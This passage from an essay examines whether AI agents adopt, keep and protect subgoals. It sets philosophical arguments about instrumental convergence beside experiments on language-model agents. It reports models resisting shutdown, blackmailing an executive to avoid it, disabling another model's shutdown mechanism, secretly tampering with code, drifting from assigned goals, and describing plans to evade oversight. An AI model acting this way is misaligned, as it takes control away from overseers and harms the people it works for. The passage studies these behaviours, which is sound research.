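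Thorstad also questions what we can learn about any actual agent from the rearrangements. Someone who values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 would become a robber if we swapped the two numbers, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of arrangements that favour crime, but hardly makes him more likely to commit a crime.

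In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramár tried to account for training. They assumed that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that leads to the best behaviour in training, and showed that in some unfamiliar situations most of these functions favour avoiding shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, also by Thorstad, rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. Someone who has learned not to steal probably won't steal an unattended albino snake, even if they have never seen one. Current AI systems also apply what they have learned to new cases, though imperfectly. So the assumption is too pessimistic in general, but it may be less so for shutdown if agents receive few shutdown requests in training. Thorstad agrees that including more of them would be sensible.

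### An agent with random desires

Gallow asks what we could predict about a superintelligent agent, called Sia, if we knew nothing about what it wanted. He models Sia's desires by drawing a random number for each way the world could turn out, representing how much Sia likes that outcome. He assumes that the expected value is the same for every outcome, that each number is as likely to be above the expected value as below it by the same amount, and that the numbers for different outcomes are independent.

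In a single choice between two acts, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other, however we describe them. So if the choice is between taking more computing power and leaving it alone, random desires give no reason to expect one over the other. With three or more acts, Sia may be more likely to choose some than others, but the chance that it chooses any given act is at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, where *n* is the number of acts. That is at least 25 percent for three acts and 12.5 percent for four.

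Gallow does find a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. If the numbers follow a bell curve, the spread of values that an act might have for Sia is proportional to

‖P‖ = √(p₁² + p₂² + …)

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the act's possible outcomes. An act with a certain outcome scores 1, while an act with four equally likely outcomes scores √(4 × 1/16) = 0.5. The certain act is therefore more likely to be the best of several, and also more likely to be the worst. This doesn't clearly favour anything on Bostrom's list. An agent that improves its own intelligence may even find its future harder to predict.

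Two more biases appear when an agent makes a series of choices. One is a bias towards options that lead to further choices. Suppose an agent sees five prizes, one a day. Each day it can take that day's prize and end the game or wait for the next, and it must take the fifth if it gets that far. If each prize is equally likely to be its favourite, there is an 80 percent chance that it will wait on the first day. Gallow shows that agents have this bias whether they are resolute and commit themselves in advance, or *sophisticated* and recalculate as they go, predicting what they will want to do later. But the bias hardly amounts to persisting with a particular means, since an agent that likes to keep its options open has a reason not to tie itself to one server.

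The other bias is towards keeping its present desires. Suppose Sia will soon choose between *a* and *b*, and could first adopt new desires that would make it choose *a*. It can either end up with *a* and new desires, or keep its present desires and get whichever of *a* and *b* it now prefers. If each of the three possible results is equally likely to be Sia's favourite, it will keep its desires two times out of three. This supports Bostrom's claim about goal preservation in simple cases, provided that Sia judges the results by its present desires.

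Gallow finds no general bias towards survival. In one example, Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so a resolute Sia with random desires is much more likely to play than to take the safe option.

He also warns that "more likely" needn't mean "likely". Someone asked to name a number up to a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't pick either. On the other side, Tarsney adds that even a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be enough to worry about.

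The most important assumption in Gallow's model is that Sia's attitudes to different outcomes are independent. An agent that wants to deliver a report by Friday likes nearly all the outcomes in which the report arrives on time. If it likes the outcome in which the report arrives at noon, we can safely guess that it also likes the one in which the report arrives a minute later. Sia's desires are random, so they have no such pattern. Gallow's model is a fair test of Bostrom's argument, which is meant to hold even when we know nothing about an agent's goals, but we can learn less from it about agents with the kinds of projects people are likely to give them.

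### When more power is better for any end

Tarsney also considers agents with random goals but reaches a more favourable conclusion. He describes an agent's position by the *prospects* it could obtain from there, where a prospect is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. Roughly, an agent has more power if it can obtain a wider range of prospects.

Tarsney defines three strengths of convergence. Suppose an agent with random goals must choose between two positions, and one gives it more power in some specified sense. Power in that sense is *weakly* convergent if the agent is always at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the other, *strictly* convergent if it is always more likely to choose it, and *absolutely* convergent if it is certain to. His results depend on how the prospects compare:

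| What the more powerful position offers | Strength of convergence |
|---|---|
| Every prospect the other offers, and some more | Strict |
| Prospects that extend beyond the other's in every direction | Absolute |
| As in the first row, but only after we relabel the outcomes | Weak |
| As in the second row, but only after we relabel the outcomes | Strict |

The absolute result holds because an agent that can do slightly better in every direction can do so in the one it cares about. Having more money might give an agent this advantage. The agent would even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to gain such an advantage. Tarsney suggests that survival typically provides one, because an agent that survives can still do nothing, which is all it can do if it is destroyed. Free information also never reduces what an agent can achieve, since the agent can ignore it.

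Real choices are rarely this simple. Reserving the server adds to an agent's options if the agent can give up the slot without losing anything. But if the reservation uses half of the agent's budget, it also removes options that the money would have bought, so neither reserving nor declining leaves open everything the other does.

Tarsney proves that no measure of power can settle all such cases for agents with unknown goals. Suppose there are three possible outcomes and an agent could be in either of two positions. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the others at a probability of 1/2 each. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/5, leaving the others at 1/5 each. An agent that likes two of the outcomes and hates the third prefers the first position, because it can rule out the one it hates and be certain of getting one it likes, while the second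 position gives it at most a 4/5 chance. An agent that wants only one of the outcomes prefers the second position, because 3/5 is better than 1/2. Which position gives an agent more useful power therefore depends on how easily the agent is satisfied.

Tarsney therefore concludes that power is a convergent goal in some clear senses, but that this may not help much to predict what agents will do in a world like ours, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things. The convergence matters more if agents have a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly any agent in his model would find that attractive, unless it already expected to do very well without it or would have to give up too much to get it.

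An agent can have even absolute power without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept whatever toppings anyone suggests, so that each could get any pizza they liked. Agents become rivals for power when they want different things and won't give way.

Tarsney's definitions concern one choice at a time, although the agent considers what it could do later when making each choice. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, ranks its future positions without regard to its past choices, and is certain that its utilities won't change. Such an agent persists in a means only while it remains the best option, and its final goal stays the same only by assumption. The results also exclude agents that object to power-seeking as such. Tarsney thinks that including them would rule out absolute convergence, though perhaps not the weaker kinds, since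 we would have no more reason to expect an aversion to power than an attraction to it.

### Better than what?

A subgoal is useful if it would *promote* an agent's goals, but philosophers disagree about what promotion is. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that the convergence thesis needs an account of promotion to succeed, and that the main existing accounts don't support the thesis's alarming conclusions.

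Bostrom seems to think that an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved, but we need to know what the action is being compared with. If we compare it with doing nothing, then doing nothing can never promote a goal. Yet an applicant who is certain to get a job unless he annoys the employer promotes his goal by doing nothing. Comparing the action with not performing it doesn't work either. Suppose an applicant would get a job by writing to either the head of department or the dean, and would write to the dean if he didn't write to the head. Writing to the head guarantees him the job, but by this standard it doesn't promote his goal, because he would have got the job anyway.

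We might instead compare the agent's chances before and after it acts. Sharadin's counterexample is an academic who has a 95 percent chance of tenure if he publishes regularly, 75 percent if he publishes sporadically and 0.1 percent if he never publishes. There is an 88 percent chance that he will choose to publish regularly, a 10 percent chance that he will publish sporadically and a 2 percent chance that he won't publish. His overall chance of tenure before he decides is

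0.88 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.02 × 0.001 ≈ 0.91

Deciding to publish sporadically lowers this to 0.75. The decision therefore works against his goal by the before-and-after standard, though it is far better than not publishing.

Sharadin's preferred solution is that an action promotes a goal only relative to some other action. Publishing sporadically promotes tenure compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly. Similarly, booking the server promotes the sales report compared with doing nothing, but not compared with asking for the smaller data set, which gave the agent a better chance of completing the report.

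So the claim that acquiring vast resources promotes almost any goal is incomplete until we say what the agent would otherwise do. Defenders can complete it by comparing acquisition with the best alternative, as a competent agent would anyway. But they would then have to show that acquiring resources beats the best alternative across a wide range of goals and situations, not just that it is better than nothing. Even that would only give agents a reason to acquire resources, and Sharadin suspects that any such reasons are very weak.

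### Ends that take time

*The Veto Variable* offers defenders a way to avoid averaging over goals. Its argument that an early shutdown lowers success at goals that take time applies whether the agent wants to deliver a report or to calculate the digits of pi. We can write the agent's expected success as

X* − *v* × L

where X* is how well the agent would do if nobody ever intervened, *v* is the chance that someone will, and L is the average loss when they do. If the agent would have a 90 percent chance of delivering a 100-point report when left alone, and there is a 10 percent chance that someone will shut it down first, its expected success falls from 90 points to 90 − 0.1 × 90 = 81.

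The argument doesn't cover every goal. An agent that can hand its work to someone else, or start a process that will finish without it, needn't keep running. The paper also assumes that the agent regards intervention as pure interference, but an agent that expects people to catch its mistakes may be better off with them watching. Suppose it would ruin the report 20 percent of the time if left alone, so it could expect 80 points. If reviewers wrongly stop it 5 percent of the time but otherwise find and fix half of its errors, it can expect 0.95 × (80 + 10) = 85.5 points, so it has a reason to keep the reviewers.

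The argument establishes that intervention lowers the chance of success for the agents it covers. This gives them a reason to make intervention less likely, but whether they should act on it depends on their options. According to *The Veto Variable*, an agent could comply with its overseers, make itself indispensable to them, influence them or remove them. If the agent stands to lose 9 points through intervention, an attempt to prevent it that works half the time can gain at most 4.5. If the attempt itself would lose the agent more than that, perhaps because someone might notice, the agent does better to comply. The potential gain also shrinks as intervention becomes rarer. At a 1 percent chance of shutdown, the agent could recover less than a point. The paper acknowledges that without knowing these amounts, we can identify an incentive but can't predict what the agent will do.

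Giving an agent kind goals would not entirely remove the incentive. An agent that wants people to flourish can't achieve this by getting rid of them, but it might still try to manage the few who can switch it off. The paper argues that many ideas of welfare would allow this, because any harm to those few would be small compared with the gain to everyone else. The harm would be much larger on theories that count living under uncontrolled power as a loss for everybody, so the protection that kind goals offer depends on what the agent's idea of welfare includes.

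Fourie's appeal to hypothetical necessity supports a similar argument. If the report needs six hours of processing, the agent must stay switched on that long, whatever the report is about. Fourie adds that such requirements can arise from a combination of ends that different parties, such as the trainers and the company that deploys the system, impose on it.

He also allows for accidents, as when Aristotle's man goes to market for vegetables and happens to meet someone who owes him money. An agent might keep a server because a script that should have released it failed. This would look like persistence, but the agent would not be pursuing a subgoal.

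An agent's goal can require something without the agent having to provide it. The report also requires electricity, but the agent doesn't need to guard the power station, because other people keep it running. An agent has reason to protect something its goal requires only if that thing is under threat, the agent can do something about the threat, and doing so is better than the alternatives. Finding another server or asking for an extension might be better than fighting for the slot.

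The agent might also give up its original goal. One AI researcher gives the example of wanting to put a cup on a table. If doing so required bringing about world peace, he wouldn't adopt world peace as a subgoal. He would leave the cup where it was, even if he had no other values that forbade pursuing world peace. People usually understand a goal like this within an ordinary context, and it no longer applies when the context changes drastically. Similarly, most people who want a coffee don't order ten to make it slightly more likely that one arrives, because they aren't trying to make getting a coffee as likely as possible.

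Someone who gives up this easily can still be good at achieving goals, since he puts cups on tables very reliably in ordinary conditions. He isn't incoherent when he stops, because he gives up the end along with the means. It is harder to say whether AI agents will have goals of this kind. Training might give them a sense of context, since they will follow instructions badly if they miss what people take for granted. But it could also produce agents that try to make success as likely as possible in any circumstances, and they would treat world peace as just a difficult step towards getting the cup on the table.

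### An instruction to stop

On Wednesday the manager tells the agent to stop working on the report. This new information might be a reason for the agent to release the server, or just a warning that someone is about to get in its way.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* discusses a theorem that Elliott Thornley published in 2024 about agents that can influence whether someone presses their shutdown button. The agent can leave the button alone, make it less likely that someone will press it, or make it more likely. It plans as Gallow's sophisticated agents do. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent cares only about the outcome of its choice, not about whether it interfered with the button. Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if it stays on will try to prevent the button from being pressed. The theorem is therefore directly about protection,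 and it doesn't rely on commitment.

The paper objects that this leaves out what people say to the agent. For example, a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk would generally rather eat it than not, but prefers to drop it when its owner says so. An agent might have similar preferences for either of two reasons.

The agent might treat the manager's instruction to stop as evidence. Suppose it wants the company to do well. The report is worth 80 points to the company, and the agent thinks there is a 1 percent chance that continuing will damage a database, with a loss of 1,000 points. Continuing is worth 80 − 10 = 70. If the instruction leads the agent to raise that chance to 10 percent, continuing is worth 80 − 100 = −20, so it stops. An agent whose only end is to deliver the report learns the same thing from the instruction but carries on, because it doesn't count the damage.

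Or the agent might care about respecting the manager's wishes. It would then consider continuing after she has told it to stop worse than continuing when she has said nothing, even if everything else turns out the same. Thornley's assumption that the agent doesn't mind interfering with the button would then be false.

Whether an instruction to stop removes an agent's reason to pursue a subgoal therefore depends on the agent's final goal. If that goal is to do what the manager wants, the agent can drop the report, and the server with it. If the goal is to produce the report, the instruction threatens that goal, and the agent has to work out whether to comply, persuade the manager or resist.

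Small differences in an agent's end can matter here. Suppose the end is to deliver the report *unless the manager tells it to stop*. The agent will stop if told to, but it may have a reason to avoid being told, for example by ignoring its messages until Friday. An agent whose end is to do what the manager wants has no such reason, because ignoring her messages wouldn't change what she wants.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that expecting catastrophe requires assuming that agents badly misunderstand human preferences or hardly care about them, even when people express them emphatically. A dog can sometimes disobey its owner without eating them. This is a fair reply to anyone who infers catastrophe from imperfect obedience. It is less reassuring about ordinary cases, since an agent could care about people's wishes in general and still value finishing its task slightly more than obeying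 one instruction to stop.

Carissa Cullen and colleagues built on Thornley's proposal for agents with no preference about when they are shut down, and trained such agents to collect coins in a simple grid world. These agents also lose a reason to keep working when more time would be useful. An agent that could collect one coin in a short game or two in a long one, and chose between them with equal probability, would average 1.5 coins instead of two. Cullen and colleagues consider this a large sacrifice for safety. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without it.

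### How far each view supports the thesis

The three views of means-end pursuit agree more about protection than about persistence. None of them implies that an agent will protect a subgoal merely because it is pursuing that subgoal. On each view, that conclusion requires further premises about the agent's ends and alternatives.

| View | Adoption | Persistence | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Commitment:** the agent keeps settled intentions until a new consideration arises | Required only if the agent keeps its end and believes it must intend this means now. Otherwise the means has to be the better choice. | Yes, even if an equally good means appears. This assumes that reconsidering takes scarce resources or that others rely on the plan. | Not from commitment itself, since losing the means is a new consideration. Resisting has to be worthwhile and compatible with the agent's other plans.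 |
| **Recalculation:** the agent works out the best means afresh each time | Yes, if the means is best once the agent has counted all its ends. | For as long as the means stays best. This assumes that the agent keeps its end, and that it can rank its options or has a rule against wasteful switching. | Yes, if the expected gain is greater than the expected loss. This assumes a real threat, no better alternative and an end that an instruction to stop doesn't cancel. |
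| **Latitude:** the agent must do enough over time but may choose how | Some sufficient means, but no particular one unless the others are worse or unavailable. | Not to a particular means, unless a deadline or the losses from switching leave no other way to do enough. | Usually optional. Required only if the agent keeps its end, no other sufficient means remains and protecting this one is compatible with its other ends. |

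## What experiments with language-model agents show

An agent that keeps its server booking all week may be committed to it, may be recalculating each morning whether to keep it, or may be obeying an instruction from the manager. Experimenters can't tell which by watching the agent, so they have to change something. They can make the subgoal useless, for example by cutting the data until the agent's own machine can process it. They can remove the goal that the booking serves by cancelling the report. Or they can add a rival instruction, such as a message from an administrator asking for the slot back.

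A committed agent and one that recalculates should both release a server they want only as a means once it becomes useless or the manager cancels the report. An agent that keeps the server anyway is acting out of inertia or for some other end. Giving the agent a conflicting instruction tests how much weight it gives its task relative to what people tell it. To distinguish commitment from recalculation, experimenters would have to offer the agent a slightly better server that it could switch to without losing anything, and see whether it ignores the offer.

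Even that result could be hard to interpret, because an agent can have good reason to keep a plan that it wouldn't choose afresh. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, works out when it does. Suppose one step of a ten-step plan fails. Making a new plan takes computation worth 4 points and repairing the old one takes 1, but the repaired plan is worth 5 points less, so the new plan is ahead by 2. But if the new plan changes eight steps, the repair changes only two, and each change causes other people half a point of trouble, repair is ahead by 1. Tewari proves that if making new plans took no resources, the trouble that changes cause others would be the only reason to keep a worse plan.

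It is also unclear where a language model could keep a commitment. Natangelo (2025) points out in *The Narrative Continuity Test* that the model retains nothing between calls, so the software around it has to resend the conversation each time. Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues (2026) report in *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* that models fail to maintain stable hidden commitments across related interactions. An agent of this kind finds its earlier decision in a written record, much as it would find a colleague's. If it treats that decision as settled, this must be because of what the record contains and how training has shaped the model's response to it.

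### Subgoals that outlast their purpose

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied *goal drift*, an agent's gradual departure from its original goal. They had four models manage a simulated investment fund: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Each model received its goal in a system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of its input.

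In one test, a subgoal stops being useful partway through. The agent's goal was to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund, but it was prompted to pursue profit first, as a step towards that goal, until the fund reached a certain size. The agent then had to notice that the fund had reached this size, sell its high-emission stocks and buy lower-emission ones.

Arike and colleagues scored drift in two ways. If an agent would normally put 80 percent of its budget into clean stocks, but put in only 60 percent after the profit phase, it scored 0.2 for drift through action. The score for drift through inaction measured how much of the final portfolio was in high-emission stocks that the agent should have sold.

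Drift grew with the length of the profit phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of trading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted only slightly after 64 rounds, which filled more than 90,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), and it did so only by failing to sell. In all the models, drift through inaction tended to be larger than drift through action. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, bought almost only the right stocks but kept many of the wrong ones.

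An agent that buys clean stocks while holding on to polluting ones has evidently registered that its aim has changed. Its old holdings are more like leftovers from the earlier task than evidence of a new final goal. GPT-4o mini is a more worrying case. When the researchers also sent it messages in favour of profit and then asked what its goal was, it named something close to profit in a large majority of runs. But the prompt specified when to switch goals, so an agent could fail the test simply by following a two-stage instruction badly.

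To find out why the agents drifted, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a meaningless message of the same length. This produced much less drift in nearly every case, so distance from the original instruction wasn't the main cause. They then kept the messages to the agent but replaced its replies with random strings. Drift rose with the number of these replies, which suggests that the models were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive. If this explanation is right, the agent persists because it imitates its past actions, whether or not they expressed a decision, rather than because of commitment or recalculation.

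Another test gave the agent one goal throughout but exposed it to critical news stories and emails from dissatisfied investors. When the prompt simply told the agent to maximise profit, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, and the two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most. Adding that profit was the agent's "one and only goal" nearly eliminated the drift. Much of the agents' apparent steadiness therefore depended on how emphatically the prompt stated the goal.

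### Taking over another agent's record

Newer models resist this pressure much better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with models released in 2025, using a more explicit prompt, and found almost no drift over 30 rounds in any model except the older GPT-4o mini. They then had the newer models continue from the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted further in the same direction. Versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the right goal.

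The result was similar when the record included a subgoal that had served its purpose. In that record, GPT-4o mini pursued low emissions as a step towards profit for 32 rounds, followed by ten more in which it should have switched to profit. Only GPT-5.1 consistently eliminated the drift within ten rounds. The other models typically put new money into profitable stocks but didn't sell their existing holdings.

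Menon and colleagues also changed the final goal itself, editing a model's system prompt after 15 rounds of pursuing profit to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the reasoning version of Claude and the GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal. Nobody pointed out the change to the models, so those that kept pursuing profit may not have noticed it, and the record of their own previous 15 rounds favored continuing.

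The models ranked differently when the system prompt called for profit and a user's message immediately afterwards called for low emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini followed the system prompt every time, while the Gemini models and the standard Claude consistently followed the user. Qwen3-235B came third in following the system prompt, although it drifted easily in other tests. So a model's obedience to its system prompt does not reliably predict whether it will drift, and neither obedience nor drift by itself shows how firmly it holds a goal.

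Drift isn't always clearly a failure, either. In another of Menon and colleagues' simulations, agents managed an emergency room queue under instructions to put insured patients first. Patients in critical condition could die while they waited, and hospital administrators sent messages urging the agent to treat the sickest first. Most of the newer models kept to their instructions. A model that moved a dying patient forward would have scored as drifting, although many people would think it had a sufficient reason. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that researchers still lack an agreed way to distinguish drift from acceptable adaptation.

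Earlier behaviour can influence a model even when no goal is at stake. *Why Did My Model Do That?* traces a case of deception by the model DeepSeek R1 to consistency with earlier behaviour that investigators had constructed for it. *DeepRewind* (2026) describes research in which agents settled on an answer too early and their later steps reinforced it. This looks more like commitment than anything in the trading tests, but it is a poor kind of commitment, because Bratman's agents reopen a question when they learn something relevant.

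During long tasks, the software often compresses the record when it becomes too long. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents that work for long periods, identifies this compression as one way goals drift. If a summary keeps the line "server booked for Thursday" but omits the report the server was booked for, the agent has a subgoal but no record of its purpose.

### Failing investments

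People often put more money into a failing project because they have already spent so much on it. An agent that did the same would give weight to an earlier decision as such, which is incompatible with recalculation. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, tested for this in OpenAI's o4-mini with an exercise that psychologists had used on people. The model chose one of two company divisions to invest in, learned how that division had performed, and then divided another $20 million between the two.

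On average, o4-mini gave the division it had chosen $14.4 million when that division had done well and $4.7 million when it had done badly. A failing division chosen by a predecessor received $5.2 million. The model therefore gave slightly less to its own failed choice than to someone else's, whereas people tend to put the most into a failing project when they chose it themselves.

Two other versions of the exercise had very different results. When two copies of the model discussed the investment as equals, they escalated their commitment to the failing division in 99.2 percent of trials, compared with 46.2 percent when one copy only advised the other. When the model played an executive who had championed the failing division for two decades, it gave that division 69 percent of the money on average. But this executive also owned stock options tied to the division and feared losing their job,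 so investing there could have been a sensible way to pursue the executive's own goals.

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found no sunk-cost effect in the open model gpt-oss-120B under any condition tried. In comparable studies of people, past spending raises the share who continue by about 35 percentage points. These tests come closer than the trading simulations to separating commitment from recalculation, and individual models behaved as recalculating agents would. However, these models read a short description of an earlier decision, while the agents that drifted had long records of action to read. A model might give no weight to a past decision described to it but still copy a long pattern of past behaviour.

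### Resisting shutdown

Drift tests measure whether an agent continues with something, but not whether it will stop others from taking away a means to its goal. In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at the safety organisation Palisade Research tested this by giving thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer more problems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs.

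Instructions made a large difference. When the prompt told models to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to zero in GPT-5 and 2 percent in o3, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its resistance to 2 percent.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examines a similar set-up, mainly with the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers ran each version 1,000 times.

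| What Gemini 2.5 Pro learned | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| It might receive a shutdown message and must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over the task, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, but shutdown comes only after it has finished the task | 100% |

The researchers counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, so the 7 percent is less alarming than it looks. In many of the failed runs, the model tried to submit answers early or save work. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 runs each. Even a perfect record over 1,000 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 percent, and the researchers don't claim that their wording would work everywhere.

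The last version is the most informative because the models had already finished the maths, so staying on would no longer help them complete the task. If they had valued continued operation for its own sake, they should still have had some reason to resist. They didn't, so in the original version they were probably protecting their operation as a means to completing the task. Google DeepMind concludes that ambiguous instructions, rather than a survival drive, caused the resistance.

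A critic replied that the instrumental convergence thesis predicts exactly this. On the critic's account, the models resisted shutdown because it would prevent them from finishing, and clear instructions worked because the models gave even more weight to following instructions. One of the DeepMind researchers responded by distinguishing two kinds of convergence. In the narrow kind, a model resists because shutdown would interfere with its current task. In the general kind, training has given it a tendency to preserve itself whatever it is doing. The researcher thought the narrow kind and instruction-following could together explain all the results.

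The critic seems right on this point. Bostrom's argument needs only the narrow kind, provided that it arises across many tasks, and he never supposed that agents would value survival for its own sake. But the experiments also show that the incentive was weak in these models, since one clear sentence outweighed it. The change of wording is hard to interpret because it both resolved an ambiguity and added a stronger instruction. *Why Did My Model Do That?* recommends varying a model's prompt or surroundings as the best way to test explanations of its behaviour, but warns that it can be hard to know what a variation has changed.

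*Revisiting the shutdown problem* gives four reasons not to infer catastrophe from Schlatter and colleagues' results. Nothing harmful depended on the maths problems, this was one study of one task, most of the stubborn resistance came from Grok 4, and Google DeepMind's clearer instructions eliminated resistance in the models it tested. These are good reasons for caution about extreme cases, but they matter less to whether agents ever protect a means to their goals. Several models did so when nobody had told them to allow the shutdown.

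Some resistance is harder to explain as a means to a task. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reports Palisade's finding that models resisted more when they learned that they would never run again. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes experiments at Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which models protected other models. For example, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of a model it had a history of positive interactions with. The prompts did not stress completing a task, and keeping another model running seems to have served no assigned goal, so this may be undesirable behaviour without being instrumental convergence. Models might have learned it from human writing about loyalty, for instance.

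The UK government's AI Security Institute tried to measure such influences more systematically in *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, which reports more than 600,000 runs with 23 models in 11 simulated settings. The researchers varied 12 features of the settings and recorded how often models acted against people's intentions. Six features were "strategic", meaning they should matter to an agent pursuing subgoals such as self-preservation. These included a threat to the model's operation and a conflict between its goals and those of its operators. The other six included the date and explicit instructions not to misbehave.

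Strategic features explained about half of the changes in behaviour. Giving the model an explicit goal, or implying that people's aims differed from its own, each multiplied the odds of unsanctioned action by roughly 1.5. Either change would raise a 10 percent rate to about 14 percent. The researchers acknowledge that this share depends on which features they chose. Still, the results make it hard to attribute all such behaviour to confusion or to treat the models as consistently pursuing goals.

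### What models write about instrumental goals

In 2025, Yufei He and colleagues built InstrumentalEval, a benchmark that tests directly for instrumental convergence. Its 76 tasks fall into six categories: evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, making copies of itself, hiding unwanted behaviour, appearing aligned for strategic reasons, and deception. In one task, a model organising a climate conference learns that influential sceptics plan to attend and has to describe how it would handle them. Another model scores the answer from 0 to 1, and answers that score at least 0.5 count as instrumental.

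*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used the benchmark to follow one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training. The model's developers first trained it on example answers, then on people's or models' preferences between pairs of answers, and finally by *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, which rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems. If learning to achieve goals makes models seek power, this last stage is a natural place to look for the effect. Alparslan and colleagues tested 16 saved versions of the model, with GPT-4o as the main judge and Gemini 2.0 Flash as a second.

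| Stage of training | Answers GPT-4o counted as instrumental | Agreement between judges | Agreement if Gemini had counted none |
|---|---|---|---|
| After example answers | 25.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| After preference training | 38.2% | 64.5% | 61.8% |
| Step 200 of reinforcement learning | 46.1% | 55.3% | 53.9% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 88.2% | 88.2% |

The rate rose early in reinforcement learning and then fell well below its starting point. Between the first and last of these versions, the model stopped giving instrumental answers on 13 tasks and started giving them on three. The rate for a larger model in the same family also fell over the two stages, from 35.5 to 22.4 percent, though it was higher than the smaller model's both times. Differences in how harmful the prompts sounded didn't explain the fall.

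Alparslan and colleagues call the judges' average agreement of 68.75 percent moderate and advise caution about the absolute rates. The problem seems more serious, because the actual agreement is almost identical to what we would see if the second judge had found nothing instrumental in any answer (last column of the table). The second judge may therefore have found hardly any instrumental reasoning at any stage. The agreement figures don't prove this, but they don't independently support the rise and fall that GPT-4o found.

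The benchmark also scores only what models write. A model that describes a way to avoid shutdown in a single answer hasn't adopted a subgoal, kept it for three days or defended it against anyone. A model might also stop mentioning such plans without becoming less likely to act on them. The results count against the simple prediction that rewarding success steadily increases talk of power-seeking, but they don't show how an agent would behave during a long task.

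### Does overreach grow with competence?

Competent pursuit of goals could plausibly commit an agent to its subgoals. An agent that gives up at every setback is useless for long projects, but as Chin observes, an agent may treat an instruction to stop as another setback to overcome. Palisade has suggested that rewarding models for correct answers in maths and coding could teach them to work around obstacles of every kind.

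Models have become much more competent at long tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In 2025, METR's Thomas Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached about an hour (as reported by Menon and colleagues). An agent can't do an hour's skilled work without taking effective means one after another, so this is strong evidence of competent means-end pursuit. It doesn't show whether the agents keep to settled plans or recalculate.

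Overreach has not always risen with capability. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment that Chin describes, models with access to a fictional company's emails learned that an executive planned to shut them down and was having an affair. The researchers had deliberately removed less harmful options, and several models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. Such blackmail is a clear case of protecting a means to a goal at someone else's expense. In 2026 Anthropic reported that training Claude on safety principles and stories about well-behaved AI had cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, and more recent Claude models score at or close to zero on the original test. But Anthropic also found other misconduct in agents working independently, including secret tampering with code, so a fall in blackmail does not necessarily mean that other kinds of overreach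 have fallen too.

Models of similar competence can also behave very differently. The three most capable models in Schlatter and colleagues' study resisted shutdown most, but when the prompt told them to comply, only Grok 4 kept resisting in most runs.

Other experiments don't show a simple trend either. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the more capable models in the trading simulation, was the best at giving up a finished subgoal. UK AISI found no clear tendency for strategic features to affect more capable models more, but it did find some evidence that these models are more sensitive to conflicts with people's goals. Competence seems to make overreach possible without determining how often it happens. Training and instructions appear to matter a great deal, which fits Thorstad's point that an agent's other goals can outweigh the usefulness of a means.

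### When models suspect a test

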